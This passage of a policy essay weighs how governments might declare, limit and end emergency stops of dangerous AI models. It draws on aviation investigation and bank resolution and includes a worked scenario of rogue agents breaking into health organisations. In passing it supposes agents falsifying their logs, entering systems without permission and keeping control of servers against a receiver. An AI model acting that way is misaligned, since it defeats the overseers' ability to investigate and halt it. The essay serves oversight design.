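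**A government official should decide when the emergency has ended and publish the decision.** Independent specialists should first assess whether the danger has passed, because both the developer and officials have reasons to misjudge it. The developer wants its revenue back, while officials may prefer to keep their powers or avoid blame for a second incident. Of the 40 legal and policy instruments that *The Law of Stop* surveys, only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully explains when a system may resume.

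### Accident investigation in aviation

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board leads the investigation. It brings in specialists from the manufacturer, the airline and the unions, but excludes their lawyers and insurers. These specialists help establish the facts, but only the board determines the probable cause. The board can demand records but can't make rules or punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the industry and decides whether to adopt the board's recommendations.

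*Beyond Training* (2026) says this separation is essential, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. American AI oversight lacks this separation, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which both promotes American technology and sent Anthropic the June letter. Aviation also protects people who report problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a confidential system that NASA runs for the FAA, and notes that aviation reporting offers limited immunity from enforcement.

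American aviation became extremely safe under this arrangement. Between a crash near Buffalo in February 2009 and a collision over Washington in January 2025, the major passenger airlines and their regional partners had no accident that killed more than one person. Better aircraft and training also contributed, so it is hard to say how much the investigations achieved. Many of those improvements, however, followed the board's recommendations.

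The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how delegation can go wrong. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. An agency can delegate testing, but it needs enough expertise of its own to notice when a company's answers are wrong.

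The comparison with AI is weakest on speed. A crash is over by the time investigators arrive, and they often take a year or two to finish, whereas an AI agent may still be acting when an investigation starts. The law also requires aircraft to carry recorders, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that governments likewise require AI companies to keep the data that investigators would need. Even then, an agent, unlike an aircraft, might falsify its log. The safety board's staff also get far more practice than any AI investigator could, because they investigate more than a thousand accidents a year, most of them in small aircraft.

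The FAA is a better model for an emergency stop than the safety board. On 11 September 2001, it shut down American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center (Ortega, 2025, *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*). Ben Sliney, the manager who gave the order to land, was on his first day in that job and did not wait for a minister's approval. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely. A duty manager therefore made the urgent decision, and a more senior official, the Secretary of Transportation, reopened the airspace two days later. Shutting down an AI model may be harder to do safely, because few hospitals have practised working without theirs, whereas pilots and controllers land aircraft every day.

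### Winding up a failing bank

When an American bank can no longer meet its obligations, its regulator closes it and appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver, which puts the FDIC in charge of the bank. If there is time before the closure, the FDIC prepares in secret and lets possible buyers examine the accounts. It typically takes over on a Friday evening, and the buyer, another private bank, takes on the customers and opens the branches on Monday morning. Contractors value the loans, and the failed bank's employees keep working.

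The FDIC handled almost 500 bank failures between 2008 and 2013, and no depositor has lost insured money since its insurance began in 1934. This is partly because it already knows the banks from regular inspections, and because banks pay into the insurance fund that covers the losses. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) applies the preparatory side of financial regulation to AI, including safety buffers, stress tests and coordinated response plans.

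Banking also shows the limits of an objective trigger. If a bank's capital falls to 2% of its assets, its regulator must normally appoint a receiver or similar manager within 90 days. Silicon Valley Bank's capital was well above the required levels in March 2023, when customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. California's regulator closed the bank the next morning because it could no longer pay. A fixed threshold makes it harder for officials to delay, but they also need a way to act on dangers that don't cross it.

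The FDIC's handling of failed banks is a less useful precedent when the AI model itself is dangerous. Bank customers can move over a weekend because money is the same at any bank, but a hospital may need weeks to approve a different model. The FDIC also takes over banks whose computers are still under the owner's control. If a public receiver took charge of an AI company while AI agents controlled its servers, the receiver would have legal authority over the servers but couldn't control them.

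Even in banking, officials sometimes abandon their plans. Swiss authorities had prepared for the failure of Credit Suisse for years, yet in March 2023 they chose a hurried takeover by its rival UBS and issued an emergency ordinance to allow it.

### How to limit the power

**Objective triggers.** Frazier would require verifiable findings, such as when a technical body independent of the company concludes that AI has disrupted the power grid. Public anxiety or an unexamined warning from a laboratory would not be enough. A fixed threshold of deaths or damage, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, is more precise but is met only after that harm has occurred. A workable law would use both harm thresholds and observable warning signs, such as an agent entering another company's systems without permission.

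**Graded measures.** Rasser proposes four levels of response:

- for a narrow way around a model's safeguards, a patch and monitoring
- for a moderate increase in what misusers can do, conditions on release, narrower access and more detailed logs
- for a high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass, temporary restrictions and compulsory fixes
- for an acute threat to national security, an emergency order, a classified review and escalation across government

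These levels suit flaws in a model that is on the market. For an agent already at large, officials also need measures aimed at particular servers and accounts. Frazier would exclude the most sweeping powers, including the power to commandeer property. This exclusion may be too broad, because isolating a server in someone else's data centre could count as commandeering it.

**Time limits.** Under Frazier's proposal, a declaration would lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature ratified it, and each renewal would need fresh evidence. Rasser's temporary orders would need a written determination within 30 days. The June order lasted 18 days, so a 14-day limit would have ended it four days sooner, and Rasser's 30-day deadline would have made no difference.

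**Court review.** Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government. Courts can rule quickly. Under American law on failing financial companies, if certain large firms contest a takeover, a federal judge has 24 hours to rule, in secret, and the government wins automatically if the judge misses the deadline. That default is generous to the government. For AI, it would be fairer to let only the narrowest measures continue after a missed deadline.

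Rasser wants the agency to publish unclassified findings. Technical details of an attack can stay secret, but the public should learn what officials thought had happened, which measure they chose and what would lead them to end it.

*The Law of Stop* would require companies to remain able to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. Regulators should test the shutdown procedure without warning, at night and with the usual decision-maker unreachable. They should also time the restart and send a fake order to see whether the company checks where it came from.

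### One alarm, two possible explanations

Suppose the law combines these limits. A duty official may order a narrow measure for up to 72 hours on preliminary evidence. Only a minister may order a broader measure, and only with a finding by independent testers. A judge must review any order still in force after a day, and every order lapses after 14 days unless a vote extends it.

At 09:00 on a Monday, a security company reports that AI agents on a rented server are breaking into four health organisations an hour. The agents run on a popular model.

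| Time | If the alarm is false | If the emergency is real |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The duty official has the server isolated | The duty official has the server isolated |
| Monday, 16:00 | A hospital association confirms that it hired the agents' owner to test its members' defences | Investigators find the same agents on two more companies' servers |
| Monday, 18:00 | The official lifts the order | A minister orders the developer to suspend those customers' access |
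| Tuesday, 18:00 | The official publishes the reasons for the mistake | A judge upholds both orders |
| Day 14 | No restriction remains | The legislature votes on whether to extend the orders |

The testing company loses eight hours of work to the false alarm. If officials had suspended the model worldwide, every hospital that used it would have had to find a substitute. In the real emergency, the agents get into four more organisations while the official spends an hour checking.

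Frazier says his reforms would not prevent a response in the first hours, but the independent finding that triggers them could. If that finding took 12 hours, the agents would break into 48 organisations in the meantime. Rasser's emergency procedure allows a temporary order only after a 72-hour review, by which time the agents would have broken into 288. He designed the procedure to check a claimed weakness in a model, for which three days may be reasonable.

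The official can't know at 09:00 which case this is. At an assumed $1 million per break-in, waiting for the 72-hour review would cost $288 million if the alarm is real. If isolating the server costs $1 million and suspending the model for everyone costs $30 million, isolation is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real is at least about 0.35%, and a general suspension when it is at least about 10%.

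If five of every 100 such alarms are real, suspending the model for all 100 would cost $3 billion and prevent $1.44 billion of damage. Isolation would cost $100 million and prevent almost as much damage, as long as the agents had not spread. These figures leave out deaths, which would justify acting on weaker evidence. At 400 break-ins an hour, even one hour of checking would be too long, and only a breaker the regulator had approved beforehand could act in time.

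The 14-day limit could also be too short in a real emergency. Ireland's health service needed 130 days to recover from a cyberattack in 2021, so responders might still be searching for hidden copies when the orders lapse. The legislature should be able to extend the isolation of particular servers without renewing every other emergency power.
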